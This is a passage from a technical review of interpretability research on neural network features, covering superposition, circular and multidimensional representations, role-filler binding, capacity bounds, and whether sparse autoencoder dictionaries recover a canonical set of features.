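For real activations, where the true features are unknown, the researchers compared how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation at a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several active directions at once. With 1,000 blocks of three directions, for example, specifying which 10 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. But larger blocks need more coordinates for each active block, which adds bits. In the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When the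 researchers allowed blocks of up to sixteen directions, the average block still used about three dimensions.

The method also gives a new account of curve detectors, a well-known early finding in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of the model's neurons detect curved lines at particular orientations, and SAEs trained on it had found still more such detectors. The new method finds one block that covers all the orientations. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate SAE latents come from the SAE method, not the network. That may be true of the latents, but the network's own neurons also each respond to only a narrow range of orientations. The block shows that one subspace can summarise these neurons, but showing that later layers use the subspace as a unit would require an intervention.

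### The same circle from one-dimensional features

A circle can also form without a multidimensional feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and then restore a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word is a separate feature that is either present or absent. January occurs with February and December more often than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

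The circle arises because overlap between directions can be useful. Overlap causes errors when features are unrelated, but when features tend to occur together, one can help reconstruct the other. For example, the word "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and the network places their directions close together. A linear readout recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, so each month still had a usable direction of its own. In a smaller experiment with twelve correlated features, the circle appeared only in networks with fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features still overlapped, but the network arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, the network had room for all the features without overlap.

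Prieto and colleagues call these presence-coding features and contrast them with value-coding features, whose coordinates are quantities that the network calculates with. Their example of value coding is a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). It also arranges the numbers in circles, although all pairs of numbers occur together equally often, because it calculates with their sines and cosines. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when the researchers kept only these coordinates, and to 3% when they removed them.

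Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two accounts in a language model:

- **Changing the training data.** If correlations produce the circle, it should disappear when every month is equally likely to occur with every other. If the task requires a circle, it should remain.
- **Mentioning two months at once.** January and July lie opposite each other, so in the plane their contributions cancel. If the model stores the presence of each month separately, a readout should still find both outside the plane. If it stores one position in the year, it can't represent both this way.
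- **Rotating the circle.** If the angle is a value, turning an activation by one seventh of a circle should move every weekday answer forward by one day.

The experiments on Mistral and Llama come closest to the third test. They support value coding for the weekday task, because the plane was enough to control the answer after the researchers had averaged away everything else. But they don't show why the circle formed. Correlations in text could have produced it during training, and the larger models could then have learned to calculate with it. GPT-2, which has the circle but not the calculation, would be consistent with this explanation. Nobody has yet run the data test on a full-sized language model.

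### Order and magnitude

A sum of word features cannot distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and one old solution is to multiply a vector for each word, called the filler, by a vector for its position, called the role. For example, let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). Adding the word vectors gives (1, 1) in either order. Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the resulting matrices gives

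$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each matrix by the subject vector and dividing by two gives the subject. The result is (1, 0), which represents cats, for the left matrix and (0, 1), which represents dogs, for the right one.

In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues reported in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks develop such representations without being designed to. They fitted a formula of this kind to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still behaved the same. Behavior was mostly unchanged in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. They could also edit the representation to move the word "clever" from the subject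 of a sentence to its object, and the model then behaved as if the sentence had described the other person as clever.

Each pair, such as "cats as subject", could instead be a one-dimensional feature with its own direction. With 1,000 words and 10 roles, this would take 10,000 directions, while the product needs only 1,010 vectors. McCoy and colleagues also found that their formula works for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject, which would not be expected if the pair features were unrelated. The result is consistent with addition, because the pairs still add up, but it suggests that the pairs are not the basic units. However, the researchers chose the roles themselves and mostly tested tasks with an obvious symbolic structure, so it is unclear how much of a model's other knowledge has this form.

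A more serious challenge to linearity comes from networks that store position by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks store a given token along the same direction at every position, but at a smaller scale the later it occurs. Similarly, the digits 3, 7 and 2 could be stored as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. Reading the 7 requires first identifying the 3 and subtracting it, and the network does the equivalent by feeding each output token back in as its next input. In effect, this is a role–filler product whose roles are all multiples of one another, so the simple linear method of recovering a filler fails.

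With 64 dimensions, interventions that assumed a separate subspace for each position never produced the right sequence, while interventions based on scale did so 87% of the time. The table compares the representations in this section on the two claims and on whether a linear readout works.

| Representation | Do contributions add up? | Is one direction per feature enough? | Does a linear readout recover the value? |
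|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays on a circle | Yes | No, a plane | Yes, as a sine and a cosine |
| Character count on a curve | Yes | No, about six dimensions | Yes, closely |
| Months with correlated directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Roles and fillers | Yes, pair by pair | Only if each pair is a feature | Yes, if the role vectors are linearly independent |
| Tokens stored by magnitude | Yes | No, positions share directions | No |

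Of these cases, only storage by magnitude contradicts the claim that separate directions make features linearly readable, and even there the activation is a sum. The circles, curves and role–filler products contradict only the assumption that the basic unit is one-dimensional. Block dictionaries also allow units with more than one dimension, but they still represent the activation as a sum.

It is also unclear whether storage by magnitude matters outside small networks. Networks with 512 or more dimensions learned separate subspaces for the positions, and the researchers did not test transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In the largest network, linear interventions worked every time, but interventions based on scale also worked about 94% of the time. So a successful intervention doesn't prove that the network stores information in the form the intervention assumes.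 The evidence from the small networks is convincing mainly because the linear alternatives failed there.

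## Whether trained networks hold more features than dimensions

A layer with n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers build dictionaries with far more latents than dimensions because they expect trained networks to represent more features than dimensions. Mathematicians have shown that this is possible, and small networks do it when trained under the right conditions. The evidence that layers of full-sized language models do it is still indirect.

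### What superposition means

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions, and Shi and colleagues adopt their definition. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, and
2. a single readout recovers the value of every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy.

The measure of accuracy is the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains:

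$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - r_i(a))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}$$

Here f_i is the feature's true value, r_i(a) is the readout's output for the activation a, and the average is over inputs. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

The first condition separates superposition from polysemanticity. In the earlier example of two perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons are polysemantic, but the dot product of the directions is zero, so the features are not in superposition.

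Two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand dimensions would satisfy both conditions, so the definition doesn't require more features than dimensions. The dispute is over the stronger claim that a layer does have more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions, n. The stronger claim is true of a layer if its packing degree is above one.

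How many features fit in a given number of dimensions depends on which readouts are allowed. With unlimited precision and no restriction on the readout, a single dimension could store any number of on-off features as decimal digits. For example, 0.101 would mean that the first and third features are present and the second is absent. No ordinary layer could read the hundredth digit of such a number, so a useful claim has to specify a kind of readout that the network itself could apply.

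### Two small cases

The smallest example is the one-dimensional layer from earlier, which stores the difference between two independent on-off features, each present with probability p. The readout applies a ReLU to the stored number to get the first feature, and to its negative to get the second.

| First feature | Second feature | Stored number | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
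| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

As the features get rarer, the R² of this ReLU readout approaches 1, while the R² of the best linear readout stays at one half. So for rare features, the packing degree is two with a ReLU readout, but no pair of features meets any reasonable accuracy threshold with a linear readout.

Sharing the dimension is worthwhile only if the features are rare. The network could instead store the first feature exactly and guess the average for the second, with an average squared error of p(1 − p). With sharing, both readings are wrong when both features are present, so the total error is 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 with only the first feature stored.

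Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When one feature is active with value t, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is exact. When two features are active with value t, the readout identifies both but gives each as t/2 instead of t. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel to zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

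*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this collision with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon of (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point. The collision disappears if at most two of the three components can be nonzero, because each point in the plane then corresponds to only one colour. Sparsity provides this restriction, but the plane can then no longer represent salmon or white.

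### How much overlap there has to be

For M directions of length one in n dimensions, there is a lower bound on the total overlap:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{M(M-n)}{n}$$

The three directions in the plane meet this bound exactly. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared dot product of 0.25, for a total of 1.5, and the formula gives 3 × 1 / 2 = 1.5.

The proof of the bound uses the M × M matrix of all the dot products. The diagonal entries are all one, so the eigenvalues sum to M. At most n eigenvalues are nonzero because the vectors lie in n dimensions. If n numbers sum to M, their squares sum to at least M²/n. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, so subtracting the M ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

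The total squared overlap grows quickly with M, but so does the number of pairs, so the average is close to 1/n once M is much larger than n. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a million features need a typical overlap of only about 0.016, and a billion would need barely more. The bound therefore doesn't usefully limit the number of features.

Features are harder to read out when many are active together, because their interference adds up. Suppose a million on-off features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and a linear readout takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. If k features are active, each reading has a typical error of √(k/4096). With 10 active features, the error is about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 almost never misclassifies a feature. With 100 active features, it is about 0.16, and roughly 700 inactive features also exceed the threshold. Raising the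 threshold to 0.75 would reduce the false readings to about one, but would miss five or six of the 100 active features.

Overlap also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. The connection from a feature to a neuron in the next layer is the dot product of the neuron's weights with the feature's direction. A neuron whose weights point along one feature's direction therefore also has weak connections, of about 0.016, to nearly all the other features. A researcher who lists the connections between features will find these by-products mixed in with the useful connections.

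Even a strong connection can mislead if another part of the network cancels its effect. Elhage and colleagues found this in a toy network trained to output the absolute values of its inputs, with too few neurons to give each feature a separate circuit. A feature excited an unrelated output through one neuron, but a second neuron inhibited that output, and the output's ReLU set the negative remainder to zero. Someone who saw only the first connection would wrongly conclude that the network links the two features.

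### How many features fit depends on the readout

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a layer needs if one linear map is to read every feature. At most k features are active on any input, their values lie between −1 and 1, and the map must get every value right to within ε on every such input. The number of dimensions that suffices is of the order of

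$$\frac{k^2 \log M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and, for a fixed ε, any arrangement needs at least the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}$$

The first result uses random directions. With enough dimensions, any two directions overlap by less than ε/k. Since at most k features are active, the total interference on any reading stays below ε.

The lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every choice of directions and readouts, including those in which a feature's readout is not parallel to its direction. Multiplying the readouts by the directions gives an M × M matrix with rank at most n and diagonal entries close to one. A theorem of Alon's shows that such a matrix must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every large enough subset of the features, which shows that each of these subsets contains an interfering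 pair. Some feature must then have at least 2k others that each shift its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of those shift it the same way, so an input with k of them active shifts the reading by more than ε.

Reading out features by sparse optimisation requires far fewer dimensions. Of all the combinations of feature values that could have produced an activation, this method picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(M/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of M if the feature directions are suitable, as random directions usually are.

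The table evaluates these formulas with natural logarithms and all constants dropped.

| Active features, k | Total features, M | Enough for one linear map | Necessary for one linear map | Enough for sparse optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 1,400 | 500 | 120 |
| 100 | 1 million | 140,000 | 20,000 | 920 |
| 100 | 1 billion | 210,000 | 35,000 | 1,600 |

These figures show how the requirements grow, not how many dimensions a real layer needs. The proof of the lower bound doesn't cover the case of 100 active features out of a million, because there it applies only to maps that may err by more than 2.24 on values that never exceed 1. But the linear requirement clearly depends much more on the number of active features than on the total number. A thousand times as many features in total raises it by 50–75%, while ten times as many active features multiplies it by 40 to 100.

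These results are compatible with the two-feature example, in which no linear readout could explain more than half of the variance, because the two measure accuracy differently. The limit in that example is general. For M independent features with equal variance in n dimensions, a linear readout explains at most n/M of their variance on average, which is 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. But a readout can explain little variance and still detect a feature reliably. An on-off feature that is present on one input in 10,000 has a variance of only about 0.0001. A readout that is off by 0.05 on every input has a squared error of 0.0025, or 25 times that variance, so its R² is far below zero. Checking whether that readout exceeds 0.5 still correctly determines, for every input, whether the feature is present.

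Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't reduce the requirement in the worst case. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds for on-off features read this way, because a ReLU can only separate inputs that a threshold on the linear reading already separates. A standard SAE's encoder is this kind of readout, so sparse optimisation may be able to recover some features that an SAE cannot. Garg and colleagues leave open how well a two-layer readout could do.

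Requiring success on every combination of features may be too strict. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a ReLU readout that only has to identify which on-off features are active. If it must succeed on every combination, the number of active features can grow like √n, even with very evenly spread directions. If the features are active at random and the readout may occasionally fail, the number can grow like n/log M. For n = 4,096 dimensions and M = 1,000,000 features, these rates give about 64 and about 300 active features, again ignoring constant factors. Features in real text are neither random nor chosen by an opponent, so the number for a language model could differ from both estimates.

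### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from those it has stored. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only one readout per neuron, so it cannot read a million features separately.

According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that computing features takes much more width than storing them. Their main task is to compute a list of Q logical ANDs, each true when two given input features are both present. If only a few outputs are true at once, storing the answers takes on the order of log Q dimensions. But a network that can be set up to produce the list in any order needs different weights for each of the Q! orderings, and distinguishing that many settings takes about Q log Q bits. A network with a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of n² bits, so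 n must be at least about √(Q log Q). For a million ANDs, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, this comes to about 4,500 neurons to compute the answers and 20 dimensions to store them.

The bound still allows far more outputs than neurons. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly achieves it. Their network uses about √Q log Q neurons and gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active. The bound applies to networks that can handle the whole family of orderings, so a network built for one list might need fewer neurons.

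Hänni and colleagues designed a simpler network, also in 2024, that computes every pairwise AND at once. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and fires only if at least two of them are present. The readout detects whether features A and B are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Some of those neurons also fire for other pairs, such as A and F, but these false alarms contribute little to the average if few features are active. The required width grows as the eighth power of log M, which is slow asymptotically. For a million features, however, that power is about 25 billion, so we can't draw conclusions about networks of realistic size from this result.

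Both networks are designed by hand, and nobody has proved that training generally reaches solutions like them. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a small trained network, in three papers that share a senior author. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than a network would get by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, so they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

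Bhagat and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2026. They showed that two other parts of the original network, a fixed random embedding and a connection that bypassed the neurons, had changed the task by mixing a small amount of every feature into the target for every other feature. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared, even when they started with a network that had the advantage and continued training it. Their curves come from single training runs, and they did not fully explain how the mixing helped.

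Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the unmixed task with different measures of error. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. The network computes the function imperfectly, as its outputs rise at only about 0.81 of the correct slope.

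The difference may come from how the two measures treat large errors. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1, so dropping a feature can give a lower loss than allowing slight interference among all of them. With the fourth power, the single large error adds a hundred times as much as the hundred small ones combined. Training can produce computation in superposition in at least one small network, but only with a suitable loss. Language models are trained with a different loss on a much richer task, so these experiments don't show which case language models resemble.

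### Indirect evidence from trained networks

Perhaps the most common argument for superposition in language models is that they must have learned more concepts than they have dimensions. Garg and colleagues say superposition appears necessary given how well the models perform. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume superposition and test their theory's predictions on dictionaries of different sizes. They found that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This supports the idea of stable units, but the stable latents don't have to outnumber the model's dimensions.

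The argument from the number of concepts is plausible, but a layer need not have a separate feature for every concept the model knows. A network can build many combinations from a few parts. In the role–filler representations, for example, 1,010 vectors were enough for 10,000 word-and-role pairs. A network can also store a fact in its weights and represent it in an activation only when it is relevant to the input.

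Polysemantic neurons are limited evidence that a network holds more features than dimensions, because they can also form without a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues found such neurons in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes favored the same neuron for several features, and a sparsity penalty or noise during training then kept those features on that neuron. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real model comes from this process, how much from feature directions that are rotated relative to the neurons, and how much from a shortage of dimensions.

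A 2023 study led by Gurnee comes closer to supporting the claim. In the early layers of Pythia, a family of language models, individual neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of tokens. This is how a feature stored in superposition should behave, but the researchers did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

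If many features share a model's n dimensions in random-looking directions, their average squared overlap is 1/n, so the error from interference should be inversely proportional to the model's width. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found this relationship in toy models in 2025, then fitted open language models and found that loss was inversely proportional to width to the power of 0.91 ± 0.04. The theory predicts an exponent of 1, or a different one if a few features are much more common than the rest.

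The match is suggestive, but the measurements of overlap come only from the final part of the model, which turns activations into predictions for each token. Liu and colleagues treat every token in the vocabulary as a feature. Vocabularies usually contain many more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so directions must overlap there regardless of training. The fit therefore provides little evidence about the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs. Other causes could also give the loss a similar exponent.

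Superposition might also explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Interference is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many overlapping features slightly so that their interference adds up in the reading of one feature. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

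According to Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues later tested the explanation on small classifiers with artificial data. The directions of the successful attacks closely matched those predicted from interference between the classes, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that superposition can make a network with too few dimensions vulnerable, but networks could also be vulnerable for other reasons, so vulnerability doesn't show that a network has superposition.

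*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that on simple tasks, in networks with capacity to spare, training them to resist attacks can raise the estimated number of features while making them more robust. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the estimate fell. The increase fits this explanation poorly, because such training should reduce superposition if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability.

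### Counting features with a sparse autoencoder

Bereska and colleagues' estimate comes from an SAE. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs, divide by the total to get its share p_i, and compute an effective number of features from the entropy of the shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If all the active latents have equal shares, F is the number of active latents. Three latents with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give an F of about 2.8. The researchers then divide F by the number of neurons and interpret a result above one as superposition.

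The method has some support. In toy models, where the right answer is known, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with that answer. Using an SAE also does not guarantee a finding of superposition, since the estimated ratio of features to dimensions was one or less for networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

In a language model, however, the estimate depends on the assumption that the latents are the network's features. If the SAE split the largest of the three latents above into two, each with half its activity, F would rise from 2.8 to 4 with no change in the network. The 32 local latents that can cover a circle in a plane would count as 32 features in two dimensions, or 16 per dimension, even if the circle is a single two-dimensional feature. Treating the number of latents as proof of superposition is circular, because researchers chose the large dictionary and the sparsity penalty on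 the assumption that many sparse features share the layer.

The estimate can also be far too low. Suppose 1,000 common features account for 90% of the activity, in equal shares, and a million rare ones share the remaining 10% equally. F is then about 2,800. By this measure, a layer with 4,096 neurons would show no superposition, even though it held over a million features. This is a serious weakness, because rare features are the ones the theory expects to share dimensions.

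### What a direct count would need

A direct test would recover the values of more than n separate features from a single layer with n dimensions. Nobody appears to have done this for a trained language model, partly because of the labour involved. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, researchers would have to list at least 4,097 properties, many of them rare. Collecting a hundred examples of a property that occurs once in 100,000 tokens takes about 10 million tokens.

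It is also hard to decide which properties belong on the list. Taking them from an SAE's latents would bring back the circularity. Properties named by people avoid that problem, but some may be mixtures of others. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional layer has 4,096 perpendicular features, and a researcher adds 1,000 labels for sums of them, such as "cat plus car". Linear probes would then read all 5,096 labels perfectly, even though the layer has no superposition. Whenever linear probes perfectly read more labels than the layer has dimensions, some of the labels must be weighted sums of others, plus a constant.

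If a network holds many more independent features than it has dimensions, linear probes must have low R², even when simply thresholding their outputs would identify each feature correctly. Counting features therefore requires either a nonlinear readout or scoring linear probes by accuracy instead of R².

A nonlinear readout must also be limited in power. If an activation preserves enough information to reconstruct the text, a powerful enough readout can compute any property of the text, including ones the network never represented separately. Even a simple readout needs a control, because Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random one-layer networks already make every pairwise AND readable. A fair test would apply the same readouts to an untrained copy of the model and count only what training added.

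The researcher would then need to find the direction along which the network writes each feature, to show that these directions overlap. A readout doesn't supply that direction, because the two can differ. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example, in which all the features have nearly parallel directions and a linear map still reads each one accurately. The required accuracy also matters. A later layer may use only a rough estimate of whether a feature is present, so a strict standard could leave out features that the network uses.

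## Whether there is one correct set of features

Researchers learn little about a network from a dictionary if a very different dictionary would describe the network just as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). Two sets count as the same if they differ only in the order, sign and scale of their directions, and features are identifiable if the activations determine them up to those differences.

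Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Researchers can instead measure stability, which is how closely dictionaries from separate training runs agree. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define a type of sparse autoencoder (SAE) as nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data always give nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values on every input. They call this a "bare minimum" because two different accounts of a network's mechanism cannot both be correct, although two runs can also agree on an incorrect account.

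### Features that always occur together

Suppose a network writes "lightning" along (1, 0) and "thunder" along (0, 1), and every text it processes mentions both or neither. If the two features always have equal values, all activations lie along (1, 1). A network with a single "thunderstorm" feature in that direction would produce the same activations, so no method could distinguish the two networks using activations alone.

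The problem remains if the values vary, for example if each can be anything from 1 to 2 when the features are present. Two latents along (2, 1) and (1, 2) then reconstruct every activation (a, b) exactly, with values (2a − b)/3 and (2b − a)/3, which are never negative. After rescaling both directions to length one, the latents' values add up to about 0.75(a + b), compared with a + b for the true directions. The standard sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the wrong pair. Every training run could converge on that pair, which would make the results perfectly stable across runs.

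A text that mentions lightning without thunder would reveal the mistake, because reconstructing (1, 0) from the wrong pair requires a negative value. Without such a text, a method biased toward perpendicular directions would get this case right, but only because of that bias, not the data. Peng and colleagues argue that networks do have a unique set of features, but they accept that nobody can separate two features that occur on exactly the same inputs.

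### When activations determine the features

Mathematicians have found conditions under which a sparse decomposition is unique. The problem is easier when the directions are already known and only the features' values must be found. Suppose two different sets of values, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same activation. Their difference then gives a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. This can't happen if every pair of directions has a dot product smaller in absolute value than 1/(2k − 1), because the other directions then overlap too little with the one that has the largest value to cancel it. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this classical condition to judge dictionaries.

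With 50 active features, the condition requires that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.01. Among a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 0.016, so the condition can guarantee unique values for at most 32 active features. But the condition is stricter than necessary, and random directions usually give unique values for many more active features.

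If the directions are unknown too, the data must show the features in many different combinations. Peng and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for rich enough data, only one dictionary with the right number of directions and active features fits the data. Their version requires the data to contain every possible set of k features, with values that vary freely within each set. For 1,000 features with 10 active at once, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, far more than any dataset could include. Some sets are also impossible, such as one that contains "labrador" but not "dog". *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends the guarantee to an unknown number of features, provided that few are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. The activations then determine the smallest set of features that could have produced them.

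An SAE may fail to find the right dictionary even when only one exists. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2025) concludes that an SAE can't fully recover features unless they are extremely sparse, and proposes reweighting the training objective when they are not. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) adds that Cui et al.'s proof of recovery applies only to directions whose dot products are zero or negative. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet this condition, so the proof can't cover a layer with many times more features than dimensions.

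*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies two further obstacles. First, a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without containing any interpretable features, for example by copying each neuron. Second, training can get stuck at a polysemantic solution, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder gives no improvement even though a better dictionary exists.

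Two SAEs can have the same dictionary of directions and still activate different latents on the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and a third unit vector halfway between them. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, but it is also 1.41 times the third. If a TopK SAE allows two active latents, its training objective favors neither description. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that achieves a certain accuracy, there is another encoder that is equally accurate but activates different latents on some share of inputs.

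They also prove a positive result, which requires a condition on the directions. Take the latents that are active on either of two inputs, and let D contain their directions. For any values z of these latents, the combined vector must have nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Here δ is a small number. The proof also assumes that both SAEs reconstruct nearly every input well, that latents occur in varied combinations, and that their values vary freely within each combination. Under these conditions, two training runs give nearly the same directions and values, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

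Real activations may break several of these assumptions. One assumption is that every latent has some pair of inputs that share it and no other latent. If "labrador" occurs only with "dog", any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog", so the assumption fails. Such hierarchies seem to be common. Peng and colleagues looked at which latents fire together in one dictionary of 131,072 latents and found 114,762 parent–child pairs. Curved features are also a problem because different sets of local latents can cover them equally well. Reconstruction is never perfect in practice, and the number of active features probably varies between inputs.

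Dorrell asks which dictionaries the standard loss can settle on, whatever the data, without assuming that true features exist. A pair of latents passes his test if each still covers its full range of values while the other is off. A pair fails if one latent turns on only while the other is active, unless their directions are identical. The standard loss therefore can't keep "dog" and "labrador" as separate overlapping latents.

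The standard loss, which penalizes the sum of the latents' values, doesn't determine a natural dictionary size. Suppose an activation is 3 times one direction plus 4 times a perpendicular one. Two latents for those directions would have values that add up to 7, but a single latent pointing straight at the activation would need a value of only 5. With no limit on the number of latents, the best dictionary therefore has a separate latent for each direction in which a data point lies, measured from the best offset. A canonical set would require a limit on size or a different objective.

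The best dictionary also depends on the text. Dorrell tested an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 and, on text like its training data, found no violations of his condition among 14 million pairs of latents. But he found violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent that tracks French loan words in English text fires so widely on French Wikipedia that it is active whenever a latent for words like "as" is active. A dictionary that is optimal for one dataset can therefore be wrong for another, even for the same network.

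### The case against a canonical set

If SAEs found canonical features, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add any that the smaller one missed. Researchers noticed early on that this often doesn't happen. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary replaced a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, with three. One responded to letters in base64, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. But Templeton and colleagues found that a large dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked altogether.

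Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to tell these cases apart. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If a new latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the new latent repeats information that the smaller dictionary already had.

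Testing every combination wasn't possible, so latents were classified with a shortcut. A latent counts as novel if its direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. This rule predicted the effect on the error fairly well in GPT-2, though two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B needed a cutoff of 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. This shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, which fits the idea that larger dictionaries find more of a fixed set of features.

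The reconstruction latents are harder to fit into that account. Some resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Swapping in such latents usually reduced the number of latents active at once. The larger dictionary therefore seemed to have combined some features as well as divided others.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It reconstructed each direction from about four of 2,304 meta-latents, explaining 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents that included science, famous people and Germany.

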